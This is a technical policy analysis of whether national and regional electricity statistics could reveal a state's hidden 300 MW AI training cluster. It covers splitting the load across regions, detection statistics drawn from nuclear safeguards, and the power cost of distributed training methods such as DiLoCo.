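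Energy figures as a whole have a worse record. Thomas Rawski's *What is happening to China's GDP statistics?* (2001) noted that official GDP had grown by 24.7% between 1997 and 2000 while energy use fell by 12.8%, and argued that growth must have been exaggerated. Chinese statisticians later raised the coal figures for those years and the fall in energy use disappeared, so at least part of the contradiction had come from bad energy data, probably because small mines that were supposed to have closed kept producing. In 2015 another revision added some 600 million tonnes to coal consumption for 2012, about 600 times the coal needed to power the cluster for a year.

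In June 2012 the *New York Times* quoted unnamed power-industry executives who said that local officials had pressed plant managers not to report the full extent of a slowdown. Those officials allegedly wanted figures that were too high, whereas hiding a cluster requires figures that are too low. Still, if the executives were right, local officials could get plants to misreport, which is the difficult part of falsifying both sides of the balance. There is also an incentive to understate consumption. Wang and colleagues warn that some data-center operators may underreport it because of costs or regulatory pressure.

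People who trust the data reply that false figures eventually contradict other figures. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) found such a case in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO₂ emissions standards in China*. After the government tightened its limits on sulfur dioxide from coal plants, monitors in the plants' smokestacks recorded a sharp fall in emissions. Satellite measurements broadly agreed for many plants but showed no matching fall around those with the toughest limits, which suggests that some of those plants misreported their emissions.

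Outside checking succeeded there, but the researchers knew which plants to examine, and the reported changes were large. The contradiction Rawski identified was also enormous, and it took years to establish which of the two figures was wrong. A false entry of 2.63 TWh would create a much smaller discrepancy than those that already exist between Chinese figures for innocent reasons.

The reply is much stronger for a small country that imports its fuel. Gas plants supplying a 300 MW cluster in Ireland would burn nearly a tenth as much gas as the whole country uses. Most Irish gas arrives through pipelines from Britain, where a British company meters it. An Irish government that wanted consistent false figures would have to persuade the British to falsify theirs or explain what else had burned the gas.

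## What splitting the load across regions does to the chance of detection

If the published figures are honest and complete, only noise in them can hide the cluster's demand, but the state can still choose where to put the chips. The effect of splitting the load depends on how many separately reported regions it reaches, because dividing a cluster within one province does not change the statistics.

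### From one region to many

Let L be the cluster's yearly electricity use and s the noise in one region's yearly demand. A cluster in a single region has a ratio of load to noise of

L / s

If the state divides the cluster equally among n regions with the same noise, each region receives L/n, and the ratio in each falls to

L / (ns)

A ten-way split therefore cuts the ratio in each region to a tenth.

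The verifier can respond by adding the n regions together. The load in the sum is L again. If the regions' errors are independent, the noise grows by less than a factor of n, because unexpectedly high demand in one region partly cancels unexpectedly low demand in another. The variances add up to ns², so the noise of the sum is s√n and the ratio is

L / (s√n)

A ten-way split then costs the verifier a factor of 3.2 instead of 10. But this sum is available only to a verifier who knows which regions to add. One who doesn't know can add all N regions of the country, which gives

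L / (s√N)

This ratio doesn't depend on n, the number of regions the state used, because splitting the load doesn't change the national total. The verifier can therefore count on at least this ratio.

### A worked example

Suppose noise is 1% of demand in each province and independent between them. The verifier again raises the alarm at twice the noise, so each figure it tests has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm.

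| Figure the verifier tests | Noise (TWh) | Load in that figure (TWh) | Ratio | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 300 TWh province with the whole cluster | 3.0 | 2.63 | 0.88 | 13% |
| One 100 TWh province with the whole cluster | 1.0 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 74% |
| Each of five 100 TWh provinces with a fifth of it | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 7% |
| The sum of those five provinces | 2.2 | 2.63 | 1.18 | 20% |
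| A nation of thirty 300 TWh provinces | 16.4 | 2.63 | 0.16 | 3% |

Splitting the cluster across five 100 TWh provinces instead of placing it in one lowers the chance of detection from 74% to 20%, if the verifier adds together the demand of the right five. That is a large drop, but a 100 TWh province is small enough for the undivided cluster to stand out. In the 300 TWh province, the verifier would probably have missed the cluster even without the split.

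### Why the verifier can't do better against the worst split

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem decades ago. They check a plant by comparing the amount of material recorded in its books with the amount they measure. An operator who wants to divert plutonium can take it all at once, or take a little in each accounting period so that no single discrepancy looks large.

*Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* (Avenhaus, 1982) treats this as a game in which the inspector fixes a false-alarm rate and chooses a test, while the operator chooses how to divide a given amount among the periods. With the false-alarm rate fixed, the players' interests in detection are exactly opposed, so the inspector doesn't need to know how much the operator fears being caught.

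The same mathematics applies to regions as to periods, and Avenhaus and Jaech's *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* covers both. The worst split for the inspector puts material in each part in proportion to how much that part's errors vary with the total (their covariance). The best test against this split uses only the overall sum. Any other split gives the inspector a better chance of detection, provided the inspector knows the split and tests for it.

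For electricity, this means that the state can reduce its detectability to the level set by the national ratio, but no lower. If N regions have equal and independent noise, an equal share in every region is the hardest split to detect, and no analysis of the regional figures then improves on the national total. Zamir (1993) reaches a similar conclusion in *Game-Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, where the inspector's equilibrium strategy is to test the cumulative total.

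Both results assume that the players know the size of the errors. A state with ten years of statistics would know that size only roughly. It might also lack power, buildings or trusted staff in some of the regions that the worst split requires. A real split would therefore probably leave the verifier some regional evidence beyond the national ratio.

### Testing many regions at once

A verifier who tests every region separately also gets more false alarms. With thirty provinces and an alarm at twice the noise in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

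1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 50%

a year. To bring that back to 2.3% for the whole country, the verifier has to raise the threshold in each province to 3.17 times the noise. The largest province in which an undivided cluster has an even chance of causing an alarm then shrinks from about 131 TWh to 83 TWh.

With only five provinces, a threshold of 2.6 is enough. The verifier then has a 51% chance of detecting an undivided cluster in one of five 100 TWh provinces, compared with 74% when it had only that province to test. If the state splits the cluster equally among all five, the chance that any province crosses the threshold is 9%, while a test of their sum has a 20% chance of detecting the cluster.

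A verifier who doesn't know whether the state has split the cluster can run both kinds of test, allowing each test half of the false alarms. The chance of detection is then at least 42% if the cluster is undivided and at least 14% if it is split. Each figure is somewhat lower than the better single test would give in that case, but the verifier has some chance of detecting the cluster either way.

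How strict the threshold should be depends on what follows an alarm. Avenhaus treats the first test as only one "action level", with further checks before anyone decides that a diversion took place. If an alarm only prompts an analyst to look at satellite images of a province, a 50% chance of at least one false alarm a year may be acceptable. That chance would be far too high if each alarm led to a public accusation.

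Adding up only the provinces that look suspicious doesn't avoid the problem. There are 142,506 ways to choose five provinces out of thirty, so some choice will always look suspicious by chance. With no cluster, the five provinces with the highest residuals would typically have a combined ratio of about 3.2, purely because the verifier picked them for being high. The real cluster adds only 1.18 to the combined ratio of the five provinces that contain it.

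### Noise that regions share

The square root in these formulas depends on independent errors. But a recession or a hot summer affects many provinces at once, and those errors don't cancel when the verifier adds the provinces together. If every pair of regions has a correlation of ρ, the ratio for the national total becomes

L / (s√(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ)))

This is the earlier formula when ρ = 0, and it becomes L/(Ns) when ρ = 1, so pooling data from more regions does not help detection if the noise is fully shared. In the nation of thirty 300 TWh provinces, the ratio is 0.16 with independent noise, 0.05 with a correlation of 0.3, and 0.03 with fully shared noise.

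American electricity sales suggest that the shared part of the states' deviations is large before any correction. If fifty equal states each had a typical deviation of 2%, close to the average for the three states measured earlier, and these deviations were independent, the national deviation would be only 0.3%. The measured national deviation is 1.7%, which would require a correlation of about 0.7 between states. Correcting for weather and economic activity should reduce this correlation, since those are the main things that states share, but it is unclear by how much.

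The correlation also changes over time. *Additive Covariance Matrix Models* (Gioia, Fasiolo and colleagues, 2022) models the uncertainty in day-ahead forecasts for the 14 regions of Britain's grid. In the model, densely populated areas such as London and the West Midlands are strongly correlated on the morning of New Year's Eve 2018, but the links between regions are weak on a night in August 2018. Increasing a storm's forecast wind and rain by 25% raises the predicted variability in Scotland and strengthens its correlations with the rest of the country.

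These are errors in a one-day forecast of demand minus local generation, so part of the shared uncertainty comes from wind and solar power. Many such errors would cancel over a year. Longer shocks cancel less and can also affect distant regions. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found that errors in day-ahead demand forecasts grew in both Florida and New York after the pandemic began, then later shrank in New York but not in Florida.

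### Comparing a region with its neighbors

Noise shared across regions, such as the effect of weather, is a problem for the national total, but comparing neighboring regions can remove it. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) points out that perfectly correlated noise is easy to subtract because it is the same everywhere.

With a correlation of 0.7 between provinces, subtracting the average of the other 29 cuts the noise in one province from s to 0.56s. This raises the signal-to-noise ratio of an undivided cluster in a 100 TWh province from 2.63 to 4.7, which is high enough to stand out even when thirty provinces are tested.

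Sites in the other provinces weaken the comparison. If n of the N provinces contain equal shares, the excess in each one over the average of all the others is

(L/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

This falls to zero when the state uses every province. The table applies it to a nation of thirty provinces of 100 TWh each. The "together" columns assume the verifier knows which provinces contain sites, so they show the best any test could achieve.

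| Provinces used | Independent noise, each province | Independent noise, together | Correlation of 0.7, each compared with the rest | Correlation of 0.7, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.10 |

Shared noise makes a concentrated cluster easier to find and an evenly spread one harder. Spreading the load over all thirty provinces cuts the ratio by a factor of 5.5 if the noise is independent between provinces, but by a factor of about 45 if the correlation is 0.7. A state therefore gains more from spreading the load, at least statistically, as the verifier gets better at comparing provinces.

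However, splitting the load thirty ways requires the state to have a site in every province, each with its own staff and power connection. The provinces must also be similar enough for equal shares to look normal in all of them, and they seldom are.

### Sudden and gradual starts

A verifier with several years of data can average over time as well as over regions. Suppose the verifier knows what normal demand would be and the errors are independent from month to month. The cluster adds 0.22 TWh a month in a 100 TWh province, where monthly noise would be about 0.29 TWh. The ratio of added demand to noise reaches 2 after about seven months of averaging.

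If the state spreads the cluster over five such provinces and the verifier adds the right five together, reaching the same ratio takes about 35 months. In general, an n-way split multiplies the waiting time by n. Splitting therefore mostly delays detection in a country that a verifier could otherwise monitor well. In the nation of thirty 300 TWh provinces, reaching a ratio of 2 from the national total would take about 156 years.

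The rule overstates how much additional years of data help the verifier when errors persist from year to year. If the errors of any two years have a correlation of 0.5, five years of data multiply the ratio by 1.3 instead of 2.2, and more data can never multiply it by more than 1.4. For the cluster split among five provinces, the ratio would rise from 1.18 to at most 1.7.

A load that starts gradually is also harder to detect, because it looks like ordinary growth. The table gives the ratio for an undivided cluster in a 100 TWh province after ten years of data. In the middle column, the verifier knows how demand would have grown without the cluster, while in the last column the verifier must estimate the level and the trend from the same ten years. Both columns assume that the verifier tests for the right starting date and pattern, and that each year's error is independent.

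| How the load starts | Normal growth known | Normal growth estimated |
|---|---|---|
| At full size in year 6 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| In equal steps over years 6 to 10 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| In equal steps over all ten years | 5.2 | 0 |

A verifier who has to estimate normal growth has a 52% chance of detecting the sudden start and a 21% chance of detecting the five-year ramp. They can't detect the ten-year ramp at all, because a straight line fits it perfectly. Knowing normal growth from another source, such as a list of new factories and declared data centers, would help far more than a better statistical test.

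If the state ramps up the cluster over five years, it gets only 60% of the computing that the cluster would have delivered at full size during that time. If the state already has all the chips, those not yet in use sit idle while newer chips make them obsolete. A cluster that takes ten years to reach full size is of little use to a state that wants a lead in AI.

Nuclear safeguards have much the same difficulty with slow diversion. *Material Balance Areas and Frequencies For Large Reprocessing Plants* explains that frequent balances over small areas reduce the uncertainty of each balance, but that "trickle diversion" remains hard to detect statistically. More frequent figures mainly help to catch a sudden change sooner.

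Frequent testing also increases the risk of false alarms. A verifier who checks the figures monthly has twelve chances a year to raise one, so each test needs a stricter threshold. Avenhaus finds that early detection can therefore conflict with a high overall chance of detection. The inspector gets the best overall chance by testing only at the end of the period and ignoring what happened in between.

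The state can react during the period too. Zamir analyzes a version of the game in which the operator may abandon a diversion after seeing a suspicious discrepancy. A government that reads its own electricity figures before publishing them could similarly run the cluster at lower power for a few months. That would reduce the evidence but also slow the training, which is one of the agreement's aims.

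### Tests for many weak signals

Statisticians have methods for cases in which many small effects are hard to see one by one. The best known is higher criticism, which John Tukey introduced with a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising:

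HC = √N × (share of tests significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

The score in the story is −0.43, where a score of 2 or more would have suggested a real effect somewhere. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea by calculating the score at many significance levels and taking the highest. They suggest using it, for example, to detect a biological attack from slightly raised symptom rates in a few places, before any one place looks alarming. Detecting a hidden cluster spread over a few provinces seems like a similar problem.

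The numbers here are much less favorable than in Donoho and Jin's simulation, which has a million tests, 1,000 of them with an effect of about twice the noise. A country might have thirty provinces, and a fifth of the cluster in a 100 TWh province is about half the noise. At the 5% level, the verifier should expect 1.5 significant provinces without a cluster and 1.9 with a fifth of the cluster in each of five provinces. This raises the expected score by only 0.34, and no other significance level raises it by much more than 0.4. In the national total, the cluster is 0.48 times the noise, so counting significant provinces does slightly worse than using the total.

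The threshold for the highest of many scores also has to be above 2. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports simulations in which a version of the test with 1,000 figures needs a threshold of 3.17 to keep false alarms at 5%.

Nor would a different test change the picture much. According to Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, the best method depends on how many of the units contain a signal:

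- If more than about the square root of the total do, pooling all the data is close to optimal. With thirty provinces, that means six or more.
- If fewer than about the fourth root do, which here means one or two provinces, testing each one separately is optimal.
- Higher criticism is most useful in between, for about three to five provinces.

These boundaries come from theory for very large numbers of units, so they are only a rough guide for thirty. The theory also covers effects in either direction, whereas a hidden cluster can only add to demand, which makes the simple sum more effective here than in that setting.

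Other comparisons find modest differences between tests. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) reports that when few units contain a signal, testing only the most extreme unit is about as powerful as higher criticism. *Higher criticism* (2014) finds that the Berk–Jones family of statistics detects sparse signals better than higher criticism over a broad range of sample sizes. *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (Walther, 2011) finds that higher criticism does better when signals are very sparse and Berk–Jones does better when they are less sparse. It proposes an average likelihood ratio that combines the strengths of both.

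Donoho and Jin calculate how rare and weak a signal can be before every method fails to detect it. Their 2004 paper leaves open whether the theory describes small samples well enough for the uses they suggest. Records from thousands of substations would be closer to the conditions these tests were designed for than thirty provincial totals are.

### Small countries with few regions

In a small country, the verifier may not need regional figures. The table compares an undivided cluster with one split equally among all regions. Noise is again 1% in each region, and the verifier accepts a 2.3% chance of a false alarm across the whole country. For the undivided cluster, the table shows the result of the better of the regional and national tests.

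| Country | Undivided, independent noise | Split, independent noise | Split, fully shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four regions of 8 TWh (about Ireland's size) | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Four regions of 50 TWh | over 99% | 74% | 25% |
| Five regions of 100 TWh | 51% | 20% | 7% |
| Thirty regions of 100 TWh | 29% | 6% | 3% |
| Thirty regions of 300 TWh | 3% | 3% | 2% |

Splitting the load changes the chance of detection most for the 200 TWh country in the middle of the table, where the size of the effect depends heavily on how much of the noise its regions share. In the smallest country, the verifier can detect the cluster from the national total however the state divides the load. In the largest, the verifier has almost no chance of detecting it even without a split.

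The national ratio determines the country size below which splitting the load can't protect the cluster. If noise is fully shared across regions, the verifier has at least an even chance of detection in a country that uses up to 131 TWh. If noise is independent between regions, that limit rises to 131√N TWh for N regions, or about 263 TWh for four. The lower figure is safer to use because a small country has few regions, and they often have the same weather and depend on the same few industries.

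An equal split can even make detection easier in a small country, because its regions rarely use equal amounts of electricity. A hypothetical country might use 30 TWh a year, with 20 TWh in the region around the capital and 2.5 TWh in each of four others. An undivided 300 MW cluster near the capital would have a ratio of 13. If the state split the cluster equally among the five regions, the ratio would fall to 2.6 around the capital but would be 21 in each of the other four, where 60 MW of new demand would add about a fifth to the region's electricity use.

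## The extra power that distributed training needs

The calculations so far assume that ten 30 MW sites do as much useful work as one 300 MW site. They usually do somewhat less, because they have to synchronize a single model over links much slower than those inside a data center. To get the same output, a state must run more chips, and this raises national electricity demand, which splitting the cluster can't lower. The increase depends mostly on how large the sites are and how well the state connects them.

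### Why several sites do less than one

An AI model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same change to their copies before starting the next step.

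The gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters. For a model with 405 billion parameters, at 16 bits per number, the gradient is about 6.5 terabits. Sending it once over a link of 100 megabits per second (Mbps), an ordinary household speed, would take 18 hours, and a large training run has a hundred thousand steps or more. Inside a data center, a single 400 Gbps link would take 16 seconds, and thousands of links work in parallel.

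Developers can avoid most of this waiting by synchronizing the copies less often, but then the copies drift apart, and their average is usually a worse model than one that learned from all the data together. Waiting lowers the electrical load a little because chips draw less power while they wait for data, whereas drift wastes part of the chips' work while they run at full power.

### How low-communication training works

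DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each site train its own copy for H steps before it contacts the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the method and its later versions. After H steps, each site reports how far its parameters have moved from their shared starting point:

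Δ = old parameters − site's new parameters

The sites average these differences and treat the average as one large gradient, which they apply to the old parameters. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and one site moves it to 0.90 and another to 0.94. The average difference is 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. DiLoCo adds momentum, which moves the parameter further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. Its developers found that this works much better than plain averaging.

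Synchronizing every H steps divides the total traffic by H, but the whole model still has to cross the link at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) splits the model into fragments and sends them in turn while training continues. In their experiments, Douillard and colleagues used 24 fragments and sent each one once every 24 steps, so one fragment left at every step. Each fragment had two steps to arrive.

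In both of these versions, a slow or broken site still holds up all the others. In the decoupled version, from April 2026, each site keeps training without waiting for the rest. After a short grace period for latecomers, a central program merges fragments from whichever sites have reported, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data. This design would help a state that has diverted several kinds of chips. In a test with two generations of Google's chips, the sites did useful work 84% of the time when they all waited for the slowest and 100% of the time when they didn't, with similar results on benchmarks.

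Sites can also compress what they send. SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo, splits the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits (at 32 bits per number) to 896, a factor of 146. Each site saves what it left out and adds it to the next round, so most of the information arrives eventually.

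### What the runs of 2026 lost

Douillard and colleagues compared decoupled training at eight simulated sites with ordinary data parallelism, using the same amount of data for both. Their largest model, with 9 billion parameters, averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks with decoupled training and 67.8% with ordinary training. On vision benchmarks, the averages were 55.3% and 56.2%, respectively. They conclude that the two methods perform equally well.

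But benchmark averages measure efficiency only roughly. When the same researchers gave a 2-billion-parameter model ten times as much data, its average score on text benchmarks under ordinary training rose from 55.1% to 61.8%. That is about two points for each doubling of the data, so a method that wasted half its computing would score only about two points lower. Scores also varied by up to a point between versions of the method that should perform alike. The experiments therefore make it unlikely that training across eight sites wastes half the computing, but they might not detect a loss of 10 to 30%.

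Trained across sixteen sites, the same small model scored 33.6% on vision, compared with 38.2% under ordinary training, although its text average barely changed. Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and more data to narrow this gap.

The bandwidth savings are much clearer. In a simulation with eight data centers and a 5-billion-parameter model, ordinary training needed 183 Gbps to keep the chips computing 90% of the time, while the decoupled version needed 3 Gbps. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training ran about as fast as with all the chips in one place. The shorter account says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization, but the full paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody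 had reserved the bandwidth that conventional training needs.

The same caution applies to DiLoCoX, another variant. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes DiLoCoX's developers as saying that it can train a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gbps links 357 times faster than ordinary synchronization. That figure mostly reflects how badly ordinary synchronization works over such links, and it doesn't measure how much the method loses compared with training at a single site.

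*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the ordinary internet. Volunteers, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Each round included up to 20 contributions. The chips computed for 20 minutes and then synchronized for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model a seventh of the size, the chips spent 82% of the time computing.

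That percentage covers only the time spent waiting. On average, 24.4 volunteers were active, but the system used the work of only 16.9, partly because it screened out poor or dishonest contributions and kept some volunteers in reserve. If all the volunteers contributed equally, about 65% of the active computing went into the model. A state with its own staff would need less screening.

The loss from drift is harder to judge. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained at one location on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are "not fully controlled". LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and improvements in training data since then could hide a substantial loss from drift.

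The run was also small compared with a covert cluster. Twenty volunteers' chips equal about 360 H100e, or half a megawatt of power, and the run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, half the strictest proposed cap.

### Many tiny nodes on slow links

Rahman models a much larger effort under much worse conditions. His nodes of at most 16 H100e are connected at 100 Mbps with a delay of 100 milliseconds. His training efficiency, η, is a product:

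η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H is the loss from synchronizing only every H steps. It equals 1 − α log₁₀ H, where α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters α is about 0.05, so 50 local steps leave 0.91.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing what the nodes send. He sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging copies that have learned different things. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and dominates the result in most of his cases.
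- η_act applies only when several nodes share one copy of the model, each holding some of its layers. They then have to compress the intermediate results that pass between them.

He multiplies the result by another factor, χ, because a small node has little memory. Sixteen H100s can hold a model of about 91 billion parameters during training. If the state has enough compute to train a larger model, it has to use the extra to train the small model on more text, which improves quality less than a larger model would. χ is the fraction of the total compute that an ideally sized model would have needed to reach the same quality.

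The table's last column gives each configuration's estimated power, based on 1.3 kW per chip for the H100 and GH200 (a similar chip with more memory) and 0.8 kW per chip for the older A100.

| Computing reached (FLOP) | Nodes | Chips in each node | Parameters (billions) | η | χ | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 | 16 H100 | 91 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 16 GH200 | 160 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
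| 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 34 | 16 GH200 | 160 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 101 | 16 GH200 | 160 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 2.1 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | 50 A100 | 250 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 25 |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2,880 | 16 H100 | 180 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 60 |
| 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 16 H100 | 180 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 98 |

Rahman looks for the cheapest configuration that reaches each target, so the chips, the model size and the way the nodes cooperate change from row to row along with the number of nodes. The η column therefore doesn't show the effect of adding nodes alone. Efficiency rises again in the last two rows because pairs of nodes share a copy of the model there, which lets the copies synchronize every 3 steps instead of every 19.

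Adding nodes brings sharply diminishing returns. Going from 34 to 101 nodes triples the number of chips but only doubles the computing in the first column. After the correction for model size, the gain is about 22%.

In the last row, the chips also seem to spend most of their time waiting. The first five rows are consistent with chips running at 40% of their peak speed for 740 days, the longest run Rahman allows. At that rate, the 75,000 chips in the last row would reach about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, even after multiplying by η, but the table shows only a fifteenth of that. The most likely reason is that paired nodes have to exchange data at every step over a 100 Mbps link. If so, the average load would be well below 98 MW.

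A single site could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 740 days with about 2,000 H100s, or 2.6 MW, so the distributed version needs 38 times as many chips. If the ratio were the same for the 300 MW cluster, matching its output with nodes this small would take almost nine million H100s, far more than any plausible hidden stock. The ratio is only a rough guide at that scale, but it suggests that tiny nodes could slowly exceed a low cap, though they couldn't replace a large cluster.

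A state that breaks a low compute cap slowly needs so little electricity that the extra power for distributed training hardly matters to a verifier. The 34 nodes that reach 10²⁵ FLOP use about 6 GWh a year, while New Hampshire's demand typically differs from its trend by 130 GWh. No regional or national total would show these nodes or the single 0.26 MW site that could do the same work.

### How far to trust the low efficiencies

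Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and models of at most 16 billion parameters. The table extrapolates them to models at least 10 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He considers most of these extrapolations pessimistic. He also makes optimistic assumptions, namely that the state has unlimited training data, will run the cluster for two years and loses nothing to late or broken nodes.

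Evidence from 2026 suggests that efficiency losses at small numbers of sites may be lower than he estimates. In his estimate, efficiency falls to 0.60 at seven nodes. A loss that large should have lowered Google's text scores at eight sites by more than a point, but they hardly changed. However, Google used small models and synchronized some part of the model at every step, so the two cases aren't fully comparable.

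Faster links make a large difference even in his own model. With 1 Gbps links instead of 100 Mbps, a state would need 16 nodes instead of 34 to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, efficiency would rise from 0.37 to 0.82, and the copies could synchronize every 2 steps. The low efficiency figures are therefore due as much to slow links as to the number of sites.

### A few large sites on fast links

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers 23 sites of roughly 300 to 800 MW next to existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. Together they draw 10 GW, and 4,800 km of dedicated fiber connects them at 6 petabits per second, 60 million times the speed of Rahman's links. At that speed the sites can average their gradients at every step instead of using DiLoCo, so the copies of the model never drift apart.

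The only loss in distributed training is the time spent waiting for sites to synchronize. Epoch AI considers a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters, for which each training step takes about 5 seconds. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the gradient takes another 190 milliseconds, so synchronizing adds less than 5% to each step. A 100-day run would take at most 105 days, an efficiency of at least 0.95. Overlapping some of the exchange with computing could reduce the loss further.

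The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Nobody has built such a network, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, because more links mean more things that can break. But the method is ordinary, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart.

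The 300 MW cluster would need much less than 6 petabits per second. At one site, it could train a model with one trillion parameters to 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. If the largest useful batch grows with the square root of the training data, as Epoch AI assumes, each step of that run would take about 20 seconds, and a 5% slowdown would allow one second for synchronizing. Ten sites in a ring could synchronize in that time with links of about 15 terabits per second. One pair of fibers in Epoch AI's design carries 51 terabits per second. Links like these require construction and special equipment, which a verifier might notice, but electricity data wouldn't reveal them.

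If the links were slower, the state could use DiLoCo instead. Ten regional sites would mean ten copies of the model, which is within the range researchers have tested. Each site would have about 23,000 H100s, enough memory for any current model, so χ would be close to 1. An efficiency between 0.8 and 0.95 seems reasonable, though nobody has published a test with sites of that size.

Smaller buildings may also have less efficient cooling. If PUE rose from 1.3 to 1.4, the load would grow by about 8%, which is more than the loss Epoch AI calculates from synchronization.

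The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to from their numbers, because they cover different kinds of splitting. A state needs only one site per region to spread its load over the regional statistics, and that kind of splitting loses little. Epoch AI notes that a thousand or more very small sites would offer little advantage, "except perhaps for concealing them". But having more sites than regions does little more to hide the load from regional electricity data.

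### From efficiency to power

Let L again be the electricity the cluster would use at one site, and let e be its training efficiency when the state divides it equally among n regions. To produce the same output, the state needs

L / e in total, and L / (ne) in each region

At an efficiency of 0.8, each of ten sites needs 37.5 MW, which is an eighth of the original load instead of a tenth. Splitting the cluster therefore increases what it adds to national electricity demand by 25%.

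The table applies this to the earlier example of a cluster split among five 100 TWh provinces. The undivided cluster had a 74% chance of raising an alarm. The two lowest efficiencies come from Rahman's rows for 34 and 101 nodes, so they would be extremely bad results for five sites.

| Efficiency | Total load (MW) | Use in a year (TWh) | Load in each province (MW) | Chance of an alarm in a given province | Chance of an alarm in the sum of the five |
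|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 300 | 2.6 | 60 | 7% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 316 | 2.8 | 63 | 7% | 22% |
| 0.80 | 375 | 3.3 | 75 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 500 | 4.4 | 100 | 13% | 48% |
| 0.37 | 811 | 7.1 | 162 | 28% | 88% |
| 0.26 | 1,154 | 10.1 | 231 | 51% | 99% |

At a training efficiency of 0.95, the effect of the extra power is negligible. At 0.8, the extra power cancels about a fifth of the concealment gained by splitting the cluster, if the verifier adds up demand across the right five provinces. At 0.37, that verifier is more likely to find the divided cluster than the undivided one.

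Whether splitting helps the state at all depends on which figures the verifier can use:

- If the verifier tests regions one at a time, splitting lowers the load in each region as long as e is above 1/n, which is 0.2 for five regions. Every plausible case passes this test.
- If the verifier knows which regions to add together and their noise is independent, e has to be above 1/√n. That is 0.45 for five regions and 0.32 for ten.
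- If the verifier uses only the national total, any loss of efficiency makes the divided cluster easier to find than the undivided one.

At the national level, the extra load matters only in a country whose electricity use is already close to the limit for detection. With noise of 1%, the limit for an even chance of detection is 131 TWh. At an efficiency of e, it rises to 131/e, which is 138 TWh at 0.95 and 164 TWh at 0.8. France, which uses 451 TWh, would have an even chance of detecting the cluster only if efficiency fell below 0.29. In the United States, even an efficiency of 0.26 would raise the yearly chance of an alarm only from about 3% to 4%, and in China the chance would hardly change.

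### When the state has no more chips

All of this assumes that the state can add chips to make up for the loss. With a fixed stock of chips, the load stays at about 300 MW but training takes longer. A run that takes T days at one site takes T/e days at several.

The run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which takes 126 days at one site, would take 132 days if distributed at an efficiency of 0.95, 157 days at 0.8 and 340 days at 0.37. A 340-day run that began on January 1 would end in early December, when a verifier would already have American electricity sales figures through September and Chinese generation figures through October.

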